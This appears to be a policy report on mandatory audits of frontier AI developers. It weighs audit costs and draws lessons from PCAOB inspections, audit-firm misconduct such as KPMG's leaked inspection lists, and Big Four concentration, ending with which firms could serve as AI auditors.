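Audit firms have invested heavily in AI, and Christina Ho thinks their clients should ask when fees will fall. Ho, a former PCAOB board member, now works for Oath CPAs, an audit firm built around AI. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she says Oath charges 25% less than traditional firms. Its software connects directly to a client's accounting and banking systems, so the client's staff do not have to gather records, and it tests every transaction instead of a sample.

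Ho has an obvious interest in saying this, and a lower price does not show that the audits are as good. She says her main worries about Oath's approach are made-up output and auditors trusting the software too readily. She also complains that fees at other firms "keep going up". Apple's audit fee rose by about 10% in fiscal 2025, though one company's fee can rise for many reasons.

Companies are also adopting AI for their own controls, which can raise the cost of an audit at first. Financial executives told GAO that auditors have to test each new system in its first year. The executives expected savings later. So far there is little sign that AI has lowered the price of a typical audit, and lawmakers should not assume it will when they estimate the cost of auditing AI developers.

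AI tools could still help with AI audits, where much of the evidence is in records too long for people to read, such as transcripts of agents at work. But an auditor that used Claude to search Anthropic's records would be relying on the product it was checking. If the auditor used another developer's model instead, Anthropic might object to showing its records to a competitor's system.

### A $5 million audit at two developers

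Suppose an AI audit costs $5 million a year and the developer spends another $5 million on staff time, in line with the finding that auditors' fees were almost half the cost of complying with Section 404. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the Illinois threshold, the fee would be 1% of revenue and the total 2%. For one with $65 billion, the fee would be 0.008% and the total 0.015%, so the smaller developer would pay 130 times as much relative to its revenue.

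A real audit of the larger developer would probably cost more, because it has more models, staff and systems to examine. But even a $50 million fee would be less than 0.1% of its revenue.

The developer would pay for the audit, but others might end up bearing the cost. The smaller developer would have to raise its prices by 2% to recover the full $10 million. If it did, many customers would switch to its larger rival, which would barely need to raise prices. The smaller developer's investors would therefore bear most of the cost, or the developer would cut other spending, possibly on its own safety research. A levy proportional to revenue, like the 0.05% in the earlier audit pool example, would cost the smaller developer only $250,000.

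Revenue can be a poor guide to what a young developer can afford. A developer just above the thresholds for the FRONTIER Act's lower tier would have averaged about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending over three years. A $5 million fee would be about 30% of its average annual revenue but 1.5% of its average annual AI spending. Investors already covering losses of this size could probably cover the audit too.

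Few developers would gain by staying below the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million. Suppose a developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales after direct costs. Avoiding $10 million in audit and staff costs would save it money only if it gave up less than $25 million in sales. Only developers that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $525 million would gain, and a growing company would not stay in that range for long. Splitting into smaller companies would not avoid the threshold either, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

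The computing threshold might be easier to avoid. A developer could stop training a model just short of 10²⁶ operations if the audit would cost more than the extra training was worth. This would not help a company that needs the most capable models to compete, and later fine-tuning also counts toward the threshold. A developer also could not avoid the audit by going private, as a small listed company can to escape Section 404(b).

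A developer might also compare the audit fee with the fine for skipping the audit. Under the May draft of the Illinois law, skipping three audits would cost at most $7 million in fines if courts treated each missed audit as one violation, compared with $15 million in fees. A large developer would be unlikely to risk the publicity, but a smaller one might prefer to pay the fine.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture shows that the largest developers can afford much more than $5 million. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, so the investment would be about 0.3% of revenue, roughly 50 times the share that Apple spends on its financial audit. But the partnership is meant to expand the capacity for independent AI assessments, according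 to The Korea Times, so the $1 billion includes the cost of building that capacity, while Apple's figure is only the fee for a yearly audit. The 0.3% could also soon be out of date, since Anthropic's revenue had grown about 14-fold in a year.

### Delay and access

A large developer loses more from a late release than from an audit fee. In the table below, a one-week delay to a new model costs each developer 2% of that week's revenue, because some customers wait or go to a rival. The audit also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that a trade secret leaks, which would cost 10% of a year's revenue. These percentages are guesses.

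| Yearly cost | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $65 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $5 million | $5 million |
| Staff time | $5 million | $5 million |
| One-week delay | $0.2 million | $25 million |
| Risk of a leak | $0.05 million | $6.5 million |
| **Total** | **About $10.3 million** | **$41.5 million** |
| **Share of revenue** | **About 2%** | **About 0.06%** |

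The fee and staff time make up almost the whole cost for the smaller developer, while a delay of a day and a half costs the larger one as much as the fee. On these assumptions, waiting four weeks for an evaluation would cost the larger developer $100 million, which may help explain why OpenAI gave SecureBio so little time with Astra. The actual cost would be lower if outsiders could test the model while the developer was still running its own tests.

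How much an audit delays a release depends on what the law requires. The Illinois audit happens once a year and does not hold up a release, so it should cause little delay unless it takes safety staff away from a launch. Hassabis's proposal to test models before release could cause much more delay.

The cost of giving auditors access is the hardest to estimate, but developers' behaviour suggests that they take it seriously. OpenAI gave METR less access than METR wanted, and Anthropic redacted some of METR's findings. Neither company saved a fee this way, so they must have been protecting something else, such as trade secrets, staff time or their reputation.

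Price is therefore likely to be the main burden for developers near the revenue threshold, while access and delay will matter more to the largest ones. Exempting small developers would remove the heaviest burden, but it could also exempt companies that need checking. The SEC notes that smaller, younger and loss-making companies are more likely to have weak financial controls, and a small AI developer may have weak safety controls for similar reasons. A small company's failure usually hurts fewer investors than a large one's, but a small AI developer with a dangerous model could cause as much harm as a large developer.

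## Whether inspecting the auditors improves audits

Readers cannot tell from a clean opinion how careful the auditor was, so the PCAOB reviews some of each firm's completed audits. A similar body for AI auditors would be worth having only if such reviews improve audits.

### How an inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects the rest at least every three years, according to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms, including the 14 in the annual group, and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

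The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors review. Inspectors pick most of them for risk. According to the National Law Review's account of the PCAOB evening for directors, an audit is more likely to be reviewed if the company has just made a large acquisition or works in a struggling industry. Inspectors pick others at random so that a firm cannot predict every choice. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a separate team chose the other four to examine particular topics, such as work that the firm sends to offshore centres.

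In each audit, inspectors concentrate on the most difficult areas. They read the work papers, which are the auditor's record of what it tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. If they think something is wrong, they discuss it with the firm and may then describe it in a written comment, which the firm can answer. The firm later receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to ask the board for changes. Once the board has approved the report, the firm can ask the SEC to review it.

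Part I.A of the report covers the most serious findings, which are audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For example, an auditor might accept a retailer's inventory figure because a manager reviews the stock count every month, without checking what that review involves. The figure may be correct, but the auditor had no good reason to vouch for it. Other parts cover lesser breaches of auditing standards and apparent breaches of the independence rules. The PCAOB identifies each audited company only by a letter and, usually, its industry.

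Inspectors also examine how the firm supervises its staff, accepts clients and sets partners' pay. Their criticisms of these quality controls go into Part II, which is secret by law at first. If the firm satisfies the board within 12 months that it has fixed the faults, Part II stays secret permanently. In 2024 the board ruled on 101 reports and found that about a third of the firms had left at least one fault unfixed. The public therefore learns about a firm's bad audits before the management problems behind them, and often never learns about those problems.

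Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another. PCAOB inspections replaced this peer review (*Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). Every three years, a firm chose and paid another firm to examine its quality controls, so the reviewer had the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed its quality controls and found them sound. One advantage of peer review was that it ended with an overall verdict on the firm, whereas the PCAOB says its reports are not meant as a rating.

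### What a deficiency rate measures

The usual measure of a firm's results is its deficiency rate, the share of reviewed audits with at least one Part I.A finding. The Big Four in the table are Deloitte, EY (Ernst & Young), KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80% of US stock market value. The figures up to 2024 come from journalist Soyoung Ho's *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and the 2025 figure comes from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

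| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (estimate) | 20% |
| 2025 | Not published by mid-2026 | 8% |

Smaller firms do much worse. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two by size, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, and BDO's was 86% in 2023. PCAOB staff link the rise in the early 2020s to the pandemic. They attribute the improvement in 2024 partly to firms bringing teams back to the office, training junior staff better and supervising them more closely.

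Inspectors target riskier audits, so a rate of 46% does not mean that 46% of all audits were bad. In EY's 2024 inspection, about a third of the audits that inspectors picked for risk had a Part I.A finding, compared with at most one of the 12 they picked at random. Twelve audits are too few to estimate the rate for all of EY's clients, but it was probably well below the published 28%.

According to Aobdia, who studied the PCAOB's inspection data, inspectors can also issue a finding for poor audit work when the company's accounts are correct. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings but have no direct access to its managers or books. Of the 18 EY audits with a Part I.A finding in 2024, one led the company to correct its accounts. That company and one other also had to report more weaknesses in their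 controls.

Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, argues in a Cato Institute article that deficiency rates are inflated because inspectors penalise auditors who reached the right answer but cannot show every prescribed step. She points out that the rates rose while companies were correcting their accounts less often. PCAOB staff say that if an auditor lacked the evidence, nobody could rely on its opinion at the time, even if it later proved correct. Ho's comparison is useful but incomplete, because some accounting errors are never discovered.

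### Whether the 2025 results are too good

The PCAOB published its 2025 results for the six largest firms on August 13, 2026. In September, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argued that the Big Four's results were implausible. EY's deficiency rate had fallen from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years. The Big Four's combined rate was 8%, but it would have been 17% if it had followed its trend since 2022, or 14% on the steeper trend since 2023. The author used Claude to calculate the odds that chance explained the whole improvement, checked the work, and reported odds of 1 in 14,000.

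That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The PCAOB warns that the mix of audits it inspects varies from year to year and that results from different years are not necessarily comparable. If inspectors chose easier audits in 2025, the rate would have fallen without any firm doing better work.

The author mainly suspects that firms persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings its inspectors had proposed. A year earlier, all four reports had the same date. This time the board dated Deloitte's and KPMG's reports May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, which could mean that it was still dealing with objections. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at EY, though ethics rules may have kept him out of any dispute over its report. The SEC could also have overruled the board. The author thinks this less likely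 because the board normally posts a redacted version of a report while the SEC reviews it, and none appeared. But firms do seek SEC review, and in 2026 the board revised an older report on another firm because of an SEC decision (PCAOB 2026).

Other evidence suggests that most of the fall happened before the new board arrived in February 2026. In September 2025 George Botic, then the acting chairman, said inspectors had done enough work to be certain the largest firms' rates would fall again. A few days later EY forecast a rate below 10%, or at most six deficient audits out of 64, according to Bloomberg Government's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). The final count was three, down from 18 the year before, so the new board could account for only a small part of the fall unless EY's forecast already assumed the firm would win some disputes. EY attributes its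 improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Other firms had also reached low rates before, such as Deloitte's 4% in 2020.

The Big Four's audits probably improved, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because the law keeps the draft inspection reports, the firms' objections and the SEC's reviews secret. A company's audit committee can ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and the PCAOB allows the auditor to answer, but ordinary investors don't have that option.

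### Whether inspected auditors do better work

Inspectors could not inspect some auditors of US-listed companies, which gives researchers a better way to test inspections than watching the rates. The PCAOB has to inspect foreign auditors too, but some governments refused it access. It gained access to firms in China only in 2022, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

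Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses in controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of adjusting their profits. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspection regime began, so differences between the countries are a less likely explanation. The effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator. Auditors might give more warnings to protect themselves, but that would not by itself explain why their clients appeared to adjust profits less.

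Investors seem to value the inspections. *Audit Regulation and Cost of Equity Capital* (2020) divides countries the same way and finds that investors demanded a lower return from companies whose auditors were open to inspection. The difference was smaller for companies with better governance, which investors had other reasons to trust.

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that after an auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets, compared with similar companies. An earlier draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, used non-US companies that were not subject to SEC or PCAOB rules but shared an auditor with companies that were, which helps separate the effect of the inspection from that of other American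 rules.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied the introduction of inspections in the United States. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's unexpected earnings once the regime covered it, as they would if they trusted the figures more. The strength of the reaction measures investors' confidence, which could rise even if audits had not improved.

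Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman reached a less favourable conclusion in 2010, finding that audit firms did not lose clients after bad inspection reports. They also thought the public had learned more from the earlier peer reviews, because the PCAOB withholds its criticisms of quality controls and gives no overall verdict.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, which Lennox wrote with Mark DeFond, gives further reasons why inspections might fail. A fault found in one risky audit may be specific to that client, so fixing it would not improve the firm's other audits. A firm may also resist fixing a fault because stricter testing raises the client's fee and produces more adverse opinions, and clients sometimes dismiss auditors for either. DeFond and Lennox nevertheless found that auditors with more deficiencies in their internal control audits later reported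 ineffective controls more often.

These studies can all be right if inspections work mainly because auditors fear the regulator. Clients may pay little attention to a bad inspection report, but an audit firm that expects further inspections, public criticism or a fine has a reason to improve its audits. The benefit of inspections would then depend on how willing the regulator is to punish firms.

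### How three audit firms cheated

After poor inspection results, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and, between 2015 and 2017, obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. Its staff reviewed some of those audits and improved the work papers before the inspectors saw them. The scheme came out after a partner who had been tipped off reported it within the firm. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

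The leak would have lowered KPMG's deficiency rate and made it misleading. If a firm prepares only the audits it knows inspectors will review, its published rate falls, but investors in its other clients are no safer.

EY paid $100 million in 2022 after admitting that many of its audit staff had cheated on exams, including the ethics test for an accounting licence. It had also withheld evidence of the cheating from SEC investigators. The penalty was larger than KPMG's, although the cheating did not concern any particular audit. Inspections rely heavily on auditors to keep honest records and answer questions truthfully, and EY's conduct gave reason to doubt that it would do either.

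The failure at BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with a very large number of small clients, was more basic. In May 2024 the SEC accused the firm of deliberately failing to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied old work papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and to stop auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

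The PCAOB inspected BF Borgers every year, as it did seven other firms outside the international networks. In 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 53% of the audits they reviewed across these eight firms. With deficiencies so common, a bad inspection result would not have been enough to identify a fraud. By the time regulators caught BF Borgers, hundreds of companies had published accounts that nobody had properly audited.

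### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, reduced the board's budget and required it to cut staff. The SEC could replace members easily because the Supreme Court had struck down a rule in 2010 that protected them from removal without good cause.

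Penalties fell before the new board took office. According to Cornerstone Research, the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came from those 28 cases. Some of the decline may be due to the change of leadership, since a new chair needs time to bring cases. But an audit firm that saw the decline would have less reason to fear a bad inspection.

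On June 9, 2026, the board proposed rescinding some of the quality-control rules that it had adopted in 2024 but that had not yet taken effect. According to Corso (2026), the largest firms would no longer need an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems. The PCAOB (2026) explained that the 2024 rules might impose unnecessary costs and that parts of them could be closer to the standards firms follow elsewhere.

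The SEC is meanwhile doing more enforcement itself. It has created a group of lawyers and accountants to pursue violations of auditing standards, although the agency's staff has shrunk by 18%. Ryan Wolfe, the chief accountant of its enforcement division, does not expect the group to second-guess auditors' judgements, according to Mondaq (2026). The group will look for fundamental failures, such as a firm that never had a second qualified person review an audit. It might well have acted against BF Borgers, but it would be less useful against an auditor that follows every procedure and still interprets each doubtful item in the client's favour.

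Christina Ho makes the fullest case for change. Besides objecting to the PCAOB's spending, she argues that its chair has too much power, because the chair runs the organisation and is the only person who can call a board meeting. About 27% of the PCAOB's enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters such as late forms, and these brought in only 6% of the penalties. She wants Congress to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC within three years. If Congress did not act, she would still transfer enforcement to the SEC, and would have inspectors concentrate on each firm's quality controls and review fewer individual audits where those controls worked.

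PCAOB chair Logothetis is already moving inspections toward evaluating a firm's whole system. Accounting Today quotes him as saying that inspectors will assess whether that system "consistently produces high-quality audits". Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the PCAOB could become obsolete unless it changes over the next three to five years.

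This makes some sense, because a fault in how a firm trains its staff can affect thousands of audits, while a single review corrects one. But the PCAOB would be relying more on firms' quality controls just as it relaxed the rules for them. The law also keeps secret the part of a report that criticizes those controls, so unless Congress changed the law, the public could learn less from the new inspections than from the old ones. And a firm willing to invent planning meetings, as BF Borgers did, could also invent evidence of good supervision.

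### California's powers over AI auditors

The PCAOB's critics and defenders disagree about how it should inspect auditors. California's Government Operations Agency will register AI auditors but has no comparable duty to inspect them.

| Power | PCAOB | California's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Register auditors | Yes | Yes, compulsory from 2029 |
| Write rules for auditors | Auditing, quality-control and independence standards, with SEC approval | Further independence standards |
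| Review finished audits | On a fixed schedule | When it investigates an alleged violation |
| Examine a firm's quality controls | At every inspection | No routine examination, though IVOs must report on their methods and governance each year |
| Punish auditors | Fines and bans, for firms and individuals | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

The inspection schedule matters because careless audits rarely produce complaints. A developer has no reason to object to a favourable report, and outsiders cannot see the auditor's papers. Whistleblowers, whom California protects, may report some bad audits, but the agency would be depending on someone to come forward, as regulators did with KPMG's leaked lists.

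Illinois gives no state body the job of inspecting the auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who licenses verifiers would receive their reports. But a report shows only what the verifier concluded, and an inspector would also need to see the work behind it.

### Inspecting ten AI audits a year

There may be only about ten compulsory AI audits a year at first, so a public inspector could review all of them. This would avoid some of the PCAOB's problems. No firm could gain by stealing the list of planned inspections, and the inspector could not skew the results by picking unusually risky audits.

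But a deficiency rate based on ten audits would be weak evidence of whether auditors were improving. Suppose each audit has a 20% chance of a serious deficiency, and better auditing would cut that to 10%. The table gives the chance of each result in a single year.

| Deficient audits out of ten | Chance if the risk is 20% | Chance if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 35% |
| One | 27% | 39% |
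| Two | 30% | 19% |
| Three or more | 32% | 7% |

One deficient audit would be unremarkable in either case. Researchers would need about 200 audits from before the improvement and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Collecting that many would take 40 years at ten audits a year.

An inspector of AI audits would therefore have to explain each finding in words. For example, it could say which safeguard the auditor had failed to test and whether the auditor had tested it since. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the inspector's reports should name the developer. The PCAOB can keep a company anonymous by replacing its name with a letter because it reviews hundreds of audits a year, but readers could easily work out which of ten AI developers was "Developer C". If the law still required anonymity, the inspector might have to leave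 out the details that made a finding useful.

The inspector would also need better evidence than a PCAOB inspector has. Because Illinois lets a developer restrict copying and note-taking, the auditor's papers might not contain enough for anyone to check the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access, which would avoid this problem. With ten audits a year, a public body could have two or three repeated, chosen at random like the back-checks in Gujarat.

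## Why so few firms audit large companies, and whether AI would follow

Thousands of public companies buy a financial audit every year, but four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit almost all of the largest companies. AI auditing might not support many firms if developers bought only ten audits a year. If it became as concentrated as financial auditing, developers would have few auditors to choose from, and regulators might be reluctant to shut down a bad one.

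### From eight firms to four

In the mid-1980s, a large American company could choose from eight big audit firms. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study that Congress ordered in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, describes how that number fell.

| Date | Event | Large firms left |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young form Ernst & Young | 7 |
| August 1989 | Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross form Deloitte & Touche | 6 |
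| 1998 | Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand form PricewaterhouseCoopers | 5 |
| 2002 | Arthur Andersen collapses after Enron | 4 |

The number could have fallen further. Ernst & Young and KPMG announced a merger in 1997 but gave it up after the Justice Department objected, according to GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008).

In 1988 the four largest audit firms audited companies that made 63% of all US public-company sales, and the next four audited another 35%. By 2002 the Big Four's share was 99%. When Andersen collapsed, all its clients needed a new auditor at once. Of the 1,085 former Andersen clients that GAO followed, only one with assets above $5 billion moved to a firm outside the Big Four.

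The Big Four still audit about 90% of US "large accelerated filers", broadly companies with a public float of at least $700 million, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). They audit only 51% of all companies registered with the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *Big Four hold onto their share of SEC market*. In Britain, they audited 97 of the 100 largest listed companies in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026). They audit 83% of the FTSE 250, the next 250 companies by size, according to Bloomberg Law's *Outside Cash Helps UK Mid-Sized Firms Grab Listed Company Audits* (2025).

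### Why smaller firms stay out

The big firms told GAO that they merged mainly to keep up with their clients, which were expanding abroad. Price Waterhouse, for example, was strong in South America, and its merger partner, Coopers & Lybrand, was strong in Europe. The mergers also spread the cost of training and new technology over more clients, and brought together firms that knew different industries.

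In 2002 the Big Four were much larger than any other US audit firm. KPMG, the smallest of them, had US revenue of $3.2 billion, and Grant Thornton, the next firm down, had $400 million. Auditing a large multinational can take hundreds of people, and a firm of Grant Thornton's size would have struggled to staff several such audits at once. GAO simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the combined firms would still lack the resources to compete for the largest clients.

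In GAO's 2008 survey, 92% of large companies gave their own size and complexity as an important reason for not using a smaller firm. Technical skill came next at 80%, then industry expertise at 67%. But 65% cited the firm's reputation, and 54% cited what shareholders, banks or underwriters expected. The last two reasons are hard for a smaller firm to overcome because it needs large clients to build the reputation that would attract them.

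The people who choose auditors may add to the problem. Britain's Competition Commission worried that these people often had Big Four backgrounds, which could restrict competition, according to PYMNTS's *U.S. Big Four influence could restrict competition in the audit market*.

About three-quarters of the smaller firms GAO surveyed in 2008 were not interested in auditing more large companies. One reason was liability. Shareholders of larger companies tend to win larger settlements, and a single failed client could ruin a firm. A jury had recently ordered BDO Seidman, then the sixth-largest firm, to pay $521.7 million, although an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Firms could not buy enough insurance to cover the largest claims.

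The other reason was that the Sarbanes-Oxley limits on non-audit services sent some consulting work to other firms, and smaller firms could take it without the risk of a large audit.

### How independence rules reduce the choice

A large company may have only one choice of auditor even when four firms audit companies of its size. GAO's 2003 report gives the example of an oil company that uses one of the Big Four as its auditor and another to run its internal audit. If the company decides to change auditors, it cannot hire the second firm, which would be auditing its own work. Two firms remain. Within the oil industry, one of them serves only small companies, and it does not bid. The other probably knows that it has no competitor and can set its price accordingly.

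GAO's example is hypothetical, but the conditions behind it are common. In GAO's 2008 survey, 96% of large companies bought some non-audit services from the Big Four, and 82% said they had three or fewer firms to choose from. In some industries, one of the four hardly competes. In agriculture, forestry and fishing, for example, one firm had 77% of the audit market and another had 1%.

A few companies told GAO that they kept at least one of the Big Four free of prohibited consulting work so that they would always have an alternative auditor. Only 9% of large companies that had kept their auditor said the independence restrictions were a very important reason for doing so, so the rules seem to matter less than the example suggests.

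### What concentration costs

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Four firms with 25% each would score 2,500. The US audit market scored 2,300 in 2006, and antitrust officials at the time considered anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. GAO estimated that the score would have risen to about 3,000 if the smallest of the Big Four had left.

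A high concentration score means that firms could overcharge, but it doesn't show that they do. GAO modeled a market in which companies chose their auditor on price alone. The model predicted that the Big Four would audit 64% of the companies in the sample, close to the actual 62.2%, so strong price competition could have produced a market like this one. In 2008 GAO found that large companies paid about 0.5% more in audit fees where the audit market in their industry was 10% more concentrated than average. By comparison, an audit of internal controls raised fees by about 45%.

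Other evidence also suggests that the four compete. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* counts how often each firm looks up the public filings of its rivals' clients. It found that rival Big Four firms' views of a company's filings tripled in the three months before the company announced a change of auditor, as one would expect if the rivals were preparing bids. But Gerakos and Syverson (2017) conclude in *Audit firms face downward-sloping demand curves* that the market is far from perfectly competitive.

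The effect of concentration on audit quality is even less certain. Most people GAO interviewed in 2008 thought audits had improved, and some credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Four, including academics and a former regulator, worried that concentration was making audits worse. These were opinions, and so many rules had changed since 2002 that nobody could isolate the effect of having fewer firms.

*Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) estimates that the disappearance of one of the Big Four would cost American companies the equivalent of $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion in lost choice. Weaker competition would probably also raise fees by $470 million to $580 million a year, or about 4% to 5% of the $11 billion that public companies paid for audits in 2010.

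The estimate is based on what happened after Andersen failed. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What would happen if Big Four became Big Three* (2014), which describes an earlier version of the study, fees rose by 0.15% for each percentage point of an industry's assets that Andersen had audited. Where Andersen had audited 20% of an industry's assets, fees would have risen by 3%. The effect lasted until at least 2010, and no smaller firm grew to take Andersen's place.

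### A firm that prosecutors could not afford to convict

Three years after Andersen's collapse, the US Justice Department had a strong criminal case against KPMG. The firm had sold wealthy people tax shelters that created billions of dollars of false losses. The SEC suspends convicted felons from practising before it, so a conviction would have ended KPMG's public company audits. KPMG had more than 1,000 public companies as clients in 2006.

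In August 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors filed a conspiracy charge but agreed to drop it if the firm kept to the deal. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said at the time that convicting an organization could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A judge dismissed the charge in 2007.

The penalty was large, about a seventh of KPMG's US revenue in 2002. But from then on, the other large firms could reasonably expect to survive even if they committed a serious crime. Fines are also limited by what a firm can survive. James Peterson, a former in-house lawyer at Andersen, calculated from the firms' 2011 results that a loss of as little as $2.2 billion could break up one of the Big Four.

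Regulators later fined KPMG for using stolen inspection lists and EY for cheating on exams, but both firms kept their clients. Regulators closed BF Borgers, a small firm that other auditors could replace, though its alleged misconduct was also more serious. Still, a threat to close a firm is much more believable when the firm can be replaced.

The FRONTIER Act relies on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence. If only two verifiers could assess biological risks, revoking one licence would leave every developer dependent on the other.

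### What France and Britain tried

For decades, France has required listed companies to appoint two audit firms, which divide the work and sign a single opinion. This lets a smaller firm audit part of a large group without having staff in every country, and gain experience and a reputation. Mazars, which is outside the Big Four, has audited some of France's largest companies this way. But a company may choose two of the Big Four, and the audit costs more because the two firms have to coordinate and review each other's work.

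It is hard to know whether this would work elsewhere. Guo and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of joint audits in Britain, but they had to base their estimate on French companies' choices, as Gerakos and Syverson explain.

British regulators first tried milder measures. In 2013 the Competition Commission told the 350 largest listed companies to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years. Oxera's *Four-ever?* (2018) found that this had not helped the smaller firms. BDO audited eight of these companies in 2013 and five in 2016. Grant Thornton audited six in both years, then announced in 2018 that it would leave the market for large audits. Mandatory bidding does little good if the smaller firms expect to lose.

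In 2019 the Commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, proposed stronger remedies. Most of the 350 companies would have needed joint auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four. The Big Four would have had to run their audit and consulting businesses separately, and the regulator would have watched how audit committees chose and supervised auditors.

The Big Four agreed to separate their British audit practices without a new law. The government replaced joint audits with a weaker plan for a smaller firm to audit some of a large company's subsidiaries, but Parliament never enacted it. By early 2026 the government had shelved its audit reforms, according to AB magazine's *Fingers in PIEs*.

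Smaller firms' share of audits among the 350 companies rose anyway, from 6% in 2020 to 13% in 2024, according to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors. They earned only 2% of the fees, so their average fee was about a seventh of the Big Four's. All 29 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved to another Big Four firm. The FRC also found that the smaller firms still did worse audits, so giving them larger clients too quickly could harm investors.

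### Few buyers as well as few sellers

Some of the causes of concentration are weaker in AI. Even a developer with thousands of staff does not keep separate accounts in 100 countries, so its auditor does not need an office in each. AI auditing is also too new for boards to have a long-established group of firms they trust.

The main obstacle to having many AI auditors is the small number of buyers. In the United States, 230 firms audit 6,286 SEC registrants. Perhaps ten AI developers will need an audit in Illinois, and at $5 million each, the market would be worth $50 million a year. Suppose an auditor spends $8 million a year on secure offices, testing tools and permanent specialists, and has $2 million left from each audit after direct costs. It would need four audits a year to break even, so ten developers could support only two such auditors.

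More auditors would give developers more choice, but each auditor would depend more on each of its clients. The table assumes that ten equal clients are divided evenly among the auditors and that the auditors have no other income.

| Auditors | Clients per auditor | Income from each client |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |

Even an auditor whose only clients were all ten developers would be well above the 4% limit in the earlier example. Specialists therefore need either other income, such as fees for auditing banks and hospitals that use AI, or a system in which the developer cannot dismiss them.

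### Who could audit a developer in January 2028

Four types of organization might do the Illinois audits.

| Type | Examples | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting and consulting firms | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, Accenture | Staff, audit experience and money to pay claims | They sell services built on developers' models |
| Specialist evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Vals AI | Knowledge of the most advanced models | Few staff, and dependence on developers for access |
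| Testing and security companies | UL Solutions, firms that test computer defences | Experience of checking products against standards | Little experience of frontier models |
| Mid-sized accounting firms | BDO, Grant Thornton | Audit experience and fewer large sales deals | Little expertise in AI safety |

A strict independence rule would remove most of the first group. Accenture promotes Anthropic's products. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Claude to its 470,000 employees, and PwC has resold ChatGPT to businesses since 2024. EY and KPMG also build services for clients on developers' models. The rule would have to allow ordinary use of a model, because almost every evaluator uses one at work.

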